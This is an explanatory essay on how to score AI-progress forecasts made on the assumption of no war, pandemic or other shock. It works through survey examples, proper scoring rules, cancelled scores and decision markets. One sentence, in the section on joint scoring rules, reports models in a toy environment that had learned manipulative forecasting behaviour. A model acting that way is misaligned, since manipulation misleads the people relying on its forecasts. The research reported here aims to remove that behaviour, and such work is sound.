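# Scoring AI forecasts that assume no major shocks

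## What a no-shock forecast says

Forecasts of AI progress estimate when AI systems will reach some milestone, or how likely they are to reach it by a given year. Many of these forecasts apply only if no war, pandemic, depression, government order or other large event interrupts the trend. Such an event is a shock, the assumption that none will occur is a no-shock clause, and a forecast with this clause is a no-shock forecast. An unconditional forecast estimates what will happen, allowing for the possibility of shocks.

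The no-shock clause can make a forecast hard to evaluate later. Statisticians have well-understood formulas for scoring a probability against an outcome, but after a shock it is unclear whether a no-shock forecast has any outcome to score it against.

### Two forecasts that carry the clause

In 2023, 2,778 AI researchers took part in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Respondents were to consider only whether such machines would be feasible, not whether they would be adopted, and to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". AI Impacts averaged the 1,714 answers into a single curve, which reached 50% in 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. Both dates are now mainly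 of historical interest because AI has advanced a lot since 2023, but the clause about disruption is still a good example of a no-shock assumption.

The condition is also old. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used the same words in a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013, where the median respondent gave 2040 as the year with an even chance. They quote a 2011 questionnaire in which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used a narrower condition, "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". A depression that halved research budgets would be a major negative disruption to science, but few people would call it a global catastrophe that halts progress.

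People who cite such results often drop the no-shock condition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, keeps it in the abstract. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists the 2047 result among its survey findings without the condition, so readers will naturally take it for an unconditional forecast.

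It is hard to tell how much the clause changed the answers. AI Impacts asked a different group of respondents, without the clause, when machines would be able to do every occupation. Their combined answer was 2116, almost seventy years later than the answer for every task. Leaving shocks in should push dates later, as happened here, and Grace and colleagues mention the clause as one possible contributor. But the occupations question also came after a series of questions about particular jobs, and they say they do not know what accounts for the gap. The clause probably explains only a minor part of it, because to explain all of it, respondents would have had to think a disruption both likely and very long-lasting.

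The condition in the surveys was explicit from the start, but the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, was less clear about its own forecasts. It regularly publishes forecasts of when AI will automate coding and then AI research. In an appendix to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, its forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that they had not made clear whether they were forecasting when milestones would actually appear, or when they would appear if nothing such as government intervention slowed progress. Their supplementary materials had implied that they were adjusting for non-technical slowdowns, but they had given the matter little thought, and some of them had explicitly assumed the opposite.

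They made every forecast conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible" because they think this is more informative than trying to weigh how likely various degrees of slowdown are. That is a fair reason for people whose models concern computing power and software. A government's decision to restrict training runs depends on factors outside those models, and mixing a guess about politics into the curve would make the technical part harder to inspect. However, readers who want to know what the world will look like in 2030 have to account for possible slowdowns themselves.

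The wording is also too strict if read literally. The condition would fail as soon as a company delayed a model for safety testing or a permit for a power station came late, so it is almost certain to fail. The example given is government intervention to slow AI down, so the intended meaning is presumably looser. By November the project had changed the wording. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers, will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". An earthquake that wrecked the main chip factories would not be deliberate, so the forecast would still apply and a miss would count against it.

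### What stays inside the forecast

Forecasters who assume no major shocks still have reasons to expect delays. In the August update, Lifland gives later dates than the group's model because the model may contain mistakes and training data may run short. He did the same for *AI 2027*, when the model's date for an AI that outperforms human programmers was December 2028 and his was 2030. Halstead lowers the model's 70% probability of automated coding by January 2030 to 60%, again largely because of things the model leaves out. These corrections belong in a no-shock forecast because they concern how hard the technical problem is.

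A no-shock forecast also includes slowdowns that the forecaster already expects. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about *AI 2027*, that if AI has not automated much work within a few years, growth in investment, chips and research staff will have to slow, since none of them can keep multiplying at the present rate. A forecaster who has included that slowdown in the forecast cannot later call it a shock. A sudden collapse in investment is harder to classify, so it helps if the forecaster says beforehand whether it would count as a shock.

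So a no-shock forecast can fail with no shock at all. If the probability was 0.5, it should fail about half the time.

### Three probabilities

In an invented example, a forecaster thinks there is a 0.6 chance of no shock by 2030. She gives AI developers a 0.5 chance of reaching some milestone by that year if no shock occurs, and a 0.1 chance if one does. The 0.1 covers reaching the milestone either before the shock or despite it.

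Her unconditional probability follows from the law of total probability, which says that the chance of an event is the average of its chances in each case, weighted by how likely each case is:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34

Multiplying out all four combinations gives the whole of what she believes:

| | Milestone reached by 2030 | Milestone not reached by 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
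| No shock | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Shock | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

She can truthfully publish either 0.34 or 0.5 with a no-shock clause. Two colleagues who share all her beliefs will seem to disagree about AI if one publishes 0.34 and the other publishes 0.5 but forgets to mention the clause. Something like this may have happened among the AI Futures Project's authors before August 2026.

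A reader cannot calculate the 0.34 from the 0.5 without also knowing the chance of a shock and the chance of the milestone if one occurs. Knowing only the chance of a shock still leaves a wide range. If that chance is 0.4, the unconditional probability could be anywhere from 0.30, if a shock rules the milestone out, to 0.70, if a shock guarantees it. Assuming that shocks never make the milestone more likely only narrows the range to between 0.30 and 0.50.

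Small monthly risks can add up to a 0.4 chance of a shock over four years. If the chance is 1% each month and the months are independent, the chance of four years without a shock is 0.99^48, or about 0.62. Lifland made a related point about writing scenarios in the AXRP interview. If each month has a 3% chance of something "super crazy", a writer who always picks the most likely course for the coming month will never include such an event, and the finished story will be too normal. At 3% a month, the chance of four years with no such event is only about 0.23. He was talking about extraordinary events in general, many of which would not slow AI down, but the same arithmetic applies to shocks.

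The 0.5 differs from a counterfactual forecast, which gives the probability that AI developers would have reached the milestone by 2030 had something prevented the shock. The 0.5 describes only futures in which no shock happens to occur. The counterfactual forecast also includes futures in which a shock was coming and somebody stopped it, and AI might be further or less far along in those. The two probabilities are equal only if the futures with a shock would have gone like the rest, apart from the shock itself. They are easy to confuse because "if there is no war" and "if we prevent the war" sound almost alike in everyday speech.

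### How to score a probability

The Brier score and the log score both compare the probability p that a forecaster gave an event with the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the squared difference, (p − y)². The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the Brier score to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a formula that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and the log score to work by Good in 1952. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open scores its users with the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

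Both scoring rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what she believes. In Waghmare and Ziegel's notation, S(P, Q) is the average score of someone who reports P when the truth follows Q, and the rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q. It is strictly proper if only the honest report reaches the minimum. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses the opposite sign, so higher scores are better, but the idea is otherwise the same.

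For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose a forecaster believes the event has probability q and reports p. With probability q the event happens and she scores (1 − p)²; otherwise she scores p². Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) comes from her actual uncertainty and does not depend on what she reports. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p = q. For the log score, the expected value is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope is zero where q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which again means p = q.

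The table applies this to the forecaster in the example, who believes the milestone has an unconditional probability of 0.34. The log scores use natural logarithms.

| Reported probability | Brier score if reached | Brier score if not reached | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.810 | 0.010 | 0.282 | 0.852 |
| 0.34 | 0.436 | 0.116 | 0.224 | 0.641 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
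| 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.354 | 0.916 |

Reporting 0.34 gives the lowest expected score in both right-hand columns. Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. If the score were the absolute difference between p and y instead of its square, the same forecaster would expect 0.45 from an honest report and 0.34 from reporting zero, so she would do best to claim that the milestone was impossible.

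The Brier and log scores treat confident errors differently. Someone who gives 1% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. The log score for the same forecast is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the stated probability approaches zero. The choice of rule can therefore matter in a contest. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules may rank imperfect forecasters differently no matter how much data there is.

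It is hard to judge a forecaster from one score. A forecast probability of 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, and one of 0.34 can look good or bad by luck. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the usual practice, which is to average each forecaster's scores over many forecasts and prefer the forecaster with the lower average. This works when every forecast has an outcome.

### A shock and a miss

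Suppose two forecasters have identical beliefs. One publishes a probability of 0.34 with no conditions, and the other publishes 0.5 with a no-shock clause. A war then breaks out in 2028, and by the end of 2030 nobody has reached the milestone. Was the 0.5 forecast wrong?

If the scorer ignores the clause and compares both numbers with what happened, the unconditional forecast gets a Brier score of 0.116 and the no-shock forecast gets 0.25. The log scores are 0.42 and 0.69. Yet the two people believed the same things about AI and about war, so the difference in their scores cannot reflect a difference in judgment. Over many such cases, the no-shock forecaster would still do worse by an average of (0.5 − 0.34)², or 0.0256 per forecast, which is the Brier score's expected penalty for misreporting. Forecasters who know that the scorer will ignore the clause therefore have a reason to publish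 0.34 and mislabel it as a no-shock forecast.

Read literally, the 0.5 forecast was neither right nor wrong, because it covered only the case in which no shock occurred. But that reading is very convenient for the forecaster. A third person, convinced that the technical problems were nearly solved, might have published 0.95 with the same clause. If 2030 had come with neither a war nor the milestone, that forecast would have scored 0.90, against 0.25 for the more cautious one. Since the war did happen, the clause applies equally to both forecasts, and we can't reliably tell from the miss alone which forecaster understood AI better.

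In the example, a shock together with a missed milestone is the most probable of the four combinations, at 0.36, and it makes up more than half of the cases in which the milestone is missed.

Waghmare and Ziegel state a theorem showing that proper scoring rules also work for forecasts that depend on circumstances. If a forecaster gives a probability for each circumstance that might arise, applying a proper rule to the probability for the circumstance that does arise rewards honesty about all of them. Here, a full forecast would be 0.1 if there is a shock and 0.5 if there is not. The no-shock forecaster published only the 0.5, so when the war came, the scorer lacked the 0.1 needed to score her.

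## Cancelling the score when a shock occurs

A scorer can avoid the problem of the missing 0.1 by scoring a no-shock forecast only if no shock occurs, and cancelling the score otherwise. Suppose for now that the forecaster and the scorer have agreed on a list of shocks that anyone can check, such as a war that shuts the main chip factories for three months. Real no-shock clauses are rarely that clear, but that is a separate problem.

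### Called-off bets

The idea comes from betting. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a conditional probability as the fair price of a bet that both sides call off if the condition fails. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts*, write the result of such a bet as

α × H × (X − p)

Here α is the stake and p is the price. X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and H is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. When H is 0, the expression is zero, so the buyer gets her money back.

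Suppose the forecaster in the running example can buy a ticket that pays $100 if AI developers reach the milestone by 2030, with a refund if a shock occurs. She gives a 0.30 chance to no shock with the milestone and 0.30 to no shock without it, so at a price of 100p dollars her expected gain is

0.30 × 100(1 − p) − 0.30 × 100p = 30 − 60p

This is zero at p = 0.5, so $50 is her fair price. In general, the fair price is the probability that the event happens and no shock occurs, divided by the probability that no shock occurs. This ratio is the definition of the event's probability conditional on no shock.

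At any other price, an opponent could exploit her. Suppose she would pay $70 for the called-off ticket, but still values a plain $100 ticket on "no shock" at $60 and one on "no shock and milestone reached" at $30. The opponent sells her the called-off ticket for $70 and seven-tenths of a "no shock" ticket for $42, and buys the combined ticket from her for $30. If a shock occurs, she gets her $70 back, loses the $42 and keeps the $30, so she loses $12 overall. If there is no shock, she also loses $12, whether or not the milestone is reached. De Finetti called a set of prices coherent if no finite combination of such bets leads to a sure loss.

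He then replaced the bet with a penalty, H × (X − p)², which is the Brier score, cancelled if the condition fails. Under this version, forecasts are coherent if no rival set of forecasts would reduce the total penalty by at least some fixed amount whatever happens. De Finetti proved that someone who wants to be coherent in both senses must use the same numbers for the bets and the penalties. But as Schervish and colleagues note, he later recognised that only the penalties give a forecaster a reason to reveal her beliefs. In a bet, a forecaster who can guess which side her opponent will take has a reason to shift the price in her favour.

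### Why the honest report is still the best one

Let h be the forecaster's probability that no shock will occur, and q her probability of the milestone if none does. She reports p. With probability 1 − h there is a shock and the forecast adds nothing to her score. With probability h there is no shock and she gets the ordinary score. So

expected score = h × (expected score given no shock)

For the Brier score, this is h × [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)].

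Her report does not change h, so she minimises the product by minimising the second factor. Under any proper scoring rule, she does that by reporting p = q. In the running example, reporting 0.5 gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.150. Reporting 0.7 gives 0.174, and reporting 0.34, her unconditional probability, gives 0.165, so she no longer has any reason to present 0.34 as her conditional forecast.

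The scorer does not need to know h, and the forecaster does not need to publish it. The method also works when shocks are related to AI progress. If shocks tend to occur in futures where AI advances quickly, the best report is still the probability of the milestone given no shock. That probability may then differ from the counterfactual forecast, which this method does not elicit.

One condition for this result is that the scorer cancels hits as well as misses. Suppose a scorer cancels misses after a shock but still counts hits. The forecaster then expects a scored hit with probability 0.34 and a scored miss with probability 0.30, so her best report is 0.34/0.64, or about 0.53. If she thought the milestone had a 0.4 chance with a shock, her best report would be about 0.61. A scorer can make this mistake without noticing, by recording a hit in 2027 and then cancelling everything still open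 when a war starts in 2029. If the clause covers the whole period to 2030, the early hit has to be cancelled too.

The forecaster must also think that h is above zero. Schervish and colleagues point out that when a condition has probability zero, coherence does not restrict the forecast. Someone certain that a shock is coming can publish any no-shock forecast without worsening their expected score.

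The forecaster also has to care only about her score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, depending on the chance of rain. If the weather forecaster is related to the owner of the hall, an ordinary score may not stop him from exaggerating that chance. Boutilier's solution is a payment that offsets what the forecaster gains from the decision, so that the payment and the gain together act as a proper score. But the mayor has to know how much the forecaster stands to gain. Someone who forecasts AI and owns shares in an AI company could similarly gain much more from a government's decision than from any score.

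The scorer should average only the forecasts that were not cancelled. A cancelled score adds zero to the total, and zero is the best possible Brier score, so including cancelled forecasts in the average makes a forecaster look better than she is. Suppose she makes 100 forecasts, a shock cancels 40, and she averages 0.25 on the other 60. Dividing her total by 100 instead of 60 would give 0.15.

### A weaker incentive

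Cancellation keeps the best report where it should be, but makes it cheaper to report something else. If the forecaster misreports by d, so that p = q + d, her expected Brier score rises by

h × d²

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) derives the same expression, summed over all conditions with a forecast. An error of 0.2 worsens the expected score by 0.04 if no shock is possible, and by 0.024 in the running example.

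| Chance of no shock | Expected cost of an error of 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.0400 |
| 0.60 | 0.0240 |
| 0.30 | 0.0120 |
| 0.10 | 0.0040 |
| 0.055 | 0.0022 |

The last row is plausible. If the risk of a shock is 1% each month, the chance of having none in the 24 years between AI Impacts' 2023 survey and its 2047 date is 0.99^288, or about 0.055.

Forecasters who have a reason to exaggerate will exaggerate more when the expected penalty is smaller. Suppose bold forecasts attract attention, and a forecaster values an exaggeration of d as much as an improvement of 0.02 × d in her Brier score. She then chooses d to minimise h × d² − 0.02 × d, which gives d = 0.01/h. With the same interest in attention, she exaggerates by 0.01 when no shock is possible, by 0.017 in the running example, and by 0.18 on the 24-year forecast.

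If the score determines a payment, the scorer can make up for this by multiplying every payment by a constant fixed beforehand. Multiplying by 1/0.6 would bring the penalty for a 0.2 error back to 0.04. A rough estimate of h is enough, because any positive constant leaves the best report unchanged. For the 24-year forecast the constant would be about 18, so most forecasters would receive nothing and the rest would win or lose a lot on one outcome. Multiplying everybody's score by the same number would not change an unpaid ranking.

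### When a forecast can bring on a shock

The derivation assumed that the report does not affect h. That assumption is safe when the shock is an earthquake, and for almost any forecast by an unknown person. It is less safe when a government's advisers or a well-known group publicly forecast fast AI progress and the shock is a government order to stop.

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of an event is 0.5. If she reports 0.5, the chance of no shock is 0.6, and her expected score is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.150, where lower is better. If she reports 0.9, the government is so alarmed that the chance of no shock falls to 0.1. Her expected score is then only 0.1 × (0.16 + 0.25) = 0.041, because the government will probably order a stop, which cancels the score.

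This happens partly because a cancelled score counts as a perfect one. The scorer could subtract 0.25 from each score before any cancellation, so that a cancelled forecast scores the same as a forecast of 0.5. But a forecaster who expects to do better than that then has a reason to avoid cancellation. Suppose she believes the probability is 0.7, and reporting 0.7 would lower the chance of no shock to 0.3, while reporting 0.6 would leave that chance at 0.6. Since lower scores are better, she would understate, because her expected score is 0.6 × (0.22 − 0.25) = −0.018 if she reports 0.6 and 0.3 × (0.21 − 0.25) = −0.012 if she reports 0.7.

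The same problem arises when she gives a forecast for every condition and the scorer uses whichever one applies. Othman and Sandholm showed this in 2010 with an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt. A decision-maker wants a certain outcome, which has a true probability of 0.5 under option 0 and 0.25 under option 1. The decision-maker asks an expert for both probabilities and chooses the option with the higher reported probability. Boeken and colleagues negate the Brier score, so higher scores are better.

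| Report for option 0 | Report for option 1 | Option taken | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 0.25 (true) | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 (false) | 0.25 (true) | 1 | −0.19 |

The second score is −0.25 × 0.75² − 0.75 × 0.25², or −0.1875 before rounding. The expert scores better by lying about option 0, because the lie makes the decision-maker choose option 1, whose outcome is easier to predict. The decision-maker did not take option 0, so nobody scores the false 0.2.

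In an AI example, suppose a government wants developers to reach some medical milestone and can either leave AI development alone (option 0) or restrict it (option 1). The 0.2 is then a no-shock forecast that was too low. It led the government to restrict development, which cancelled the forecast and halved the chance of the milestone.

Boeken and colleagues call a set of conditional forecasts observationally correct if it gives the true probability for every condition that still has some chance of occurring after publication. They call it counterfactually correct if it gives the true probability for the conditions that publication has ruled out. The false report in the table is counterfactually incorrect but observationally correct, because its 0.25 for option 1 is right.

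A forecast that assumes no shock is "counterfactual" in the sense used here only if publication makes a shock certain. In the running example, a shock and no shock are both possible after the forecaster publishes, so observational correctness covers both her 0.5 and her 0.1. A war in 2028 would not make the 0.5 counterfactual in this sense.

The clause can also make a correct forecast possible when no unconditional forecast can be correct. In another of Boeken and colleagues' examples, officials impose social distancing if a forecaster gives more than a 0.5 chance of many Covid-19 cases, and the distancing always prevents them. Without distancing, there are always many cases. Every unconditional forecast is then wrong, because a forecast above 0.5 triggers the distancing that prevents the cases, and any other forecast guarantees them. A forecaster can still be right by giving a probability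 of 1 without distancing and 0 with it. A forecast of fast AI progress that provokes a moratorium could work the same way.

This solution requires that the forecast have no further effect on the outcome once the condition is fixed, which Boeken and colleagues call forecast-invariance. A no-shock forecast that attracts investment to AI would violate this requirement.

But even forecast-invariance does not guarantee honest reports. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail to elicit even observationally correct forecasts. Their theorem covers any rule, including the Brier and log scores, under which a slightly wrong forecast on an easy question has a better expected score than a correct forecast on a hard one. For any such rule, a false report scores best under at least one way that forecasts could influence the condition.

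The paper proves this with an example. Suppose the event has probability 0.5 under a hard condition and 0.1 under an easy one. A government brings about the easy condition only if the forecaster reports 0.2 for it, and otherwise brings about the hard one. Lower scores are again better. An honest forecaster reports 0.1 for the easy condition, so she always faces the hard one and expects a score of 0.25. If she instead reports 0.2, she faces the easy condition and expects 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. This time her false report is about the condition that occurs.

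Making the government's choice partly random does not solve the problem. If the government follows this rule half the time and picks a condition by coin toss the other half, an honest report scores 0.21 and the false report still does better, at about 0.14.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty that holds for every way people might react to a forecast. It does not imply that every influential forecaster will lie, and no government would react to exactly 0.2. If a forecast does not influence the shock, the earlier derivation still holds.

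### Removing the reward for influence

Research on this problem grew out of decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. Traders bet on what will happen under each of several possible actions, a decision-maker uses the prices to choose one action, and the market voids all bets on the others. Each bet is a called-off bet whose condition, the choice of action, depends on the prices.

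In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees with the forecast for B but believes A's chance is 70%. She earns money by improving a forecast, and she can only improve the one for A, so she gains nothing if the manager hires B. She therefore has an incentive to push down the market's forecast for B until the manager hires A.

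Their remedy is for the manager to choose at random, with known probabilities, and to divide each score by the probability of the action taken. If the manager takes action a with probability d(a), the expected score is

Σ d(a) × [1/d(a)] × s(a) = Σ s(a)

where s(a) is the expected ordinary score of the forecast for action a. The probabilities cancel, so the expert gains nothing by changing them. In Othman and Sandholm's example, with lower scores better, honesty now gives an expected total of 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375. The false 0.2 adds 0.3² = 0.09, whatever it does to the decision.

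Chen and colleagues prove that strict incentives for honesty require every action to have some chance of being chosen. So the decision-maker must sometimes take an action that is worse according to the forecasts. If an action has a 1% chance of being chosen, its scores must be multiplied by 100, and the decision-maker's largest possible payout grows without limit as that chance approaches zero.

This remedy is mostly impractical for shocks. Governments are unlikely to decide by lottery whether to halt AI development, and nobody knows the exact probability of a war. Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether an unbiased estimate of the weighted score exists when the probabilities are unknown.

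*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) avoids the lottery by scoring experts on a proxy, something the decision-maker will see whatever she chooses. In the simplest version, the proxy is a private signal she already has about one of the options. The experts' scores no longer depend on her choice, so the decision-maker can take the option that looks best. For an AI forecast, a proxy might be a technical result due before any shock is likely. It is hard to find a proxy closely enough related to the final milestone, and the relationship matters because experts are scored only on the proxy.

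Boeken and colleagues propose directly removing the advantage of easy questions. The lie in Othman and Sandholm's example paid off because it led to a smaller q(1 − q), the uncertainty term in the expected Brier score. If the scorer estimates and subtracts that term, only the penalty for error remains. Their estimate requires at least two outcomes under each condition. That may be possible for traffic forecasts, but a question about whether developers will reach a milestone by 2030 produces only one outcome.

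Another approach is to pay the expert according to how well things turn out. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe this as giving or selling the expert shares in the decision-maker's project. In Othman and Sandholm's example, if a share pays $1 when the desired outcome happens, an honest report makes the share worth 50 cents and the lie makes it worth 25 cents, so the expert wants the better option chosen.

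This approach loses information. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from the recommendation itself, the decision-maker can give an expert strict incentives to reveal only the recommended action's expected value to her. If the only thing that matters is a single yes-or-no outcome, she can calculate its probability from that value. But a government deciding on AI policy also cares about jobs, security and much else, so an expert could misstate the chance of a milestone without penalty, as long as the overall expected value stayed the same. The government would also have to write down how much it values every outcome. If it uses several experts, it must not let them bet against the project, or some would profit if it went badly.

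Boeken and colleagues restore some of the lost incentive by adding a proper score to the payment, kept too small to make a worse action attractive. In the example, the options differ by 0.25 in expected value, so an accuracy bonus of up to 0.2 would be safe. The decision-maker needs to know beforehand that the gap is at least that large.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, instead makes forecasters compete by giving each one her own score minus the average score of the others. If a forecaster steers the decision towards an easier question, it becomes easier for everyone, so her relative score stays the same. The decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each option. Suppose two forecasters face Othman and Sandholm's example and one reports the false 0.2 for option 0. The other's 0.5 still makes option 0 look best, so the decision-maker takes it, and the forecaster who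 lied expects to lose to her rival by 0.09. If she instead reports 0.6 for option 1, the decision-maker takes that option and she expects to lose by 0.35², or about 0.12.

This requires neither a lottery nor a list of the decision-maker's values. Hudson trained models with this kind of score in a toy environment, where it made their predictions more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour they had already learned. However, the main theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and people who forecast AI disagree widely.

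In the developer example, suppose a rival reports 60% for A and 80% for B, the expert still believes 70% and 80%, and the manager averages their forecasts. Hudson proves that averaging works when both forecasters know the truth, but these two disagree about A. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and she ties with her rival. If she instead reports 70% for A and 40% for B, the averages are 65% and 60%, the manager hires A, and she expects to beat her rival by 0.01. The manager could prevent this by believing the more favourable forecast for each developer, but few governments would commit to treating conflicting advice that way.

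For most no-shock forecasts, simply cancelling the score is probably good enough, because one person's forecast hardly changes the chance of a war or a pandemic. A more elaborate method is most justified when a government is consulting a few forecasters about a policy that would itself count as the shock.

### Conditional questions on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms already cancel scores routinely. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* describes a format in which a "parent" question supplies the condition and a "child" question asks about the outcome. In its example, the parent was whether Microsoft's Bing would have 5% of the search engine market by March 2024, and the child was whether the market value of Alphabet, which owns Google, would be below $1 trillion by 2025. The community gave the child a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it didn't.

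Metaculus scores only the forecast that matches what happened to the parent. If Bing falls short of 5% and Alphabet's value drops below $1 trillion, Metaculus ignores the 56% and scores the 44% like any other forecast of an event that happened. With natural logarithms, that gives a log score of 0.82.

A pair of conditional forecasts can supply the number that was missing after the war in 2028. The parent question would be "Will a shock on this list occur by 2030?" and the child "Will developers reach the milestone by 2030?" The forecaster from the running example gives the milestone a 0.1 chance if a shock occurs and a 0.5 chance if none does. The war occurs and developers don't reach the milestone by the end of 2030, so the platform cancels the 0.5 and scores the 0.1, giving a Brier score of 0.01. The platform always scores one of her two forecasts, but it doesn't test her 0.4 chance of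 a shock unless she also forecasts the parent question.

Her incentive to be accurate is split between the two branches. An error of 0.2 adds 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 to her expected penalty if it is in the no-shock forecast, and 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016 if it is in the shock forecast. A good score on her 0.1 forecast for the shock branch is evidence of how well she understands the effect of shocks on AI development, which may be a poor guide to how well she understands AI development without them. The 0.95 forecaster from the earlier example could also enter 0.1 for the shock branch and would get the same score of 0.01.

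*Metaculus Introduces Conditional Continuous Questions* explains that Metaculus later allowed child questions with a range of possible answers. A forecaster could therefore give a full range of dates for an AI milestone if a shock occurs and another if it doesn't. The parent must still be a yes-or-no question, so treating a two-month recession differently from a world war requires a separate pair for each.

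## Deciding whether a shock has occurred

Somebody must decide that a shock occurred before a scorer can cancel a score. After a miss, the forecaster has a reason to claim there was a shock, which her rivals have a reason to deny. The wording of the no-shock clause mostly determines how much they can dispute.

### Three kinds of clause

Some clauses list events and give each one a threshold, such as "a war that shuts the main chip factories for three months". Anyone can check a clause like this against the news, but the list may leave something out. If it names only wars and pandemics, and a solar storm wrecks power grids for a year, the scorer still has to count any resulting miss against the forecast. Thresholds also treat similar events differently, since a fourteen-week closure cancels the score but an eleven-week closure doesn't.

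Other clauses use a general phrase, such as "major negative disruption" in AI Impacts' surveys. That phrase would cover the solar storm, but honest people can disagree about what counts as major. Suppose a third of the no-shock futures in the running example contain a recession that might count. The milestone has a 0.3 chance in those futures and a 0.6 chance in the others. If the recession doesn't count as major, the forecaster should publish 0.5, as before. If it does, she should publish 0.6. Two people with identical beliefs about the future could therefore publish different numbers.

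A clause can also describe an ideal that the real world may never exactly match, such as the AI Futures Project's "as fast as is technically feasible".

### When "other things equal" makes a claim untestable

Philosophers call clauses of this kind *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "other things being equal", and have long argued about them. Economists hold, for example, that a rise in demand raises prices, other things being equal, and most generalisations outside physics need a similar qualification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) separates definite clauses, which specify the disturbing factors they exclude, from indefinite ones, which exclude any disturbing factor. A clause that excludes "major negative disruption" is mostly indefinite, but replacing that phrase with a list of shocks would make it definite.

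A generalisation such as "all As are Bs" is usually false, because something somewhere interferes. Adding an indefinite clause such as "if nothing interferes" allows for the exceptions, but the claim may then mean only that As are Bs except when they aren't. The forecasting equivalent is "developers will reach the milestone by 2030 unless something stops them".

Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, argue that claims qualified by "other things being equal" are untestable. Suppose a scientist holds that, other things being equal, all Fs are Gs, and she finds an F. She can't infer that it is a G, or even that it probably is, because other things may not be equal. To get a prediction, she has to assume that they are. If she can state that assumption in a form people can check, she can replace the vague clause with it and has an ordinary law. If she can't, her test depends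 on an untestable assumption.

Earman and colleagues call a clause "lazy" if its author could have spelled it out but didn't bother. By this standard, a general phrase in a forecast is harmless if it stands for a list the forecaster could produce on request. Their objection applies when no such list exists.

Georges Rey and Paul Pietroski defended indefinite clauses in 1995. On their account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, someone who asserts a law with such a clause promises that whenever the law fails, she will be able to cite the factor that interfered, and there must be evidence for that factor apart from the failure itself. A forecaster breaks this promise if she explains a miss by saying that AI researchers must have lost heart, with no evidence except the miss. She could cite a war, because a war leaves evidence that has nothing to do with AI.

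Earman and colleagues reply that the promise is too easy to keep. Many white substances are safe to eat, and chemists can explain from its chemical structure why each of the others is dangerous. Yet nobody concludes that white substances are safe, other things being equal. Similarly, any four-year period will contain a chip shortage, a lawsuit and a delayed power station, all well documented, that each slowed somebody down. A forecaster who recklessly gave a probability of 0.95 could cite these events as easily as one who had good reasons for it. The scorer therefore needs both independent evidence that an event happened and a rule, fixed beforehand, for how large it must be to count as a shock.

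Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, is more tolerant of vague wording. He thinks a clause is clear enough if people can give reasons for calling a factor disturbing without first checking whether the prediction came true. In his example, Jones says he can run a four-minute mile except on a muddy track, or with a hurt leg, "or something like that". A twisted ankle the night before would be a fair excuse, although Jones didn't list it. But Jones fails on a dry track in good health, and his clause loses its meaning when he claims that a race on the third Sunday in March is relevantly similar to the exceptions he listed.

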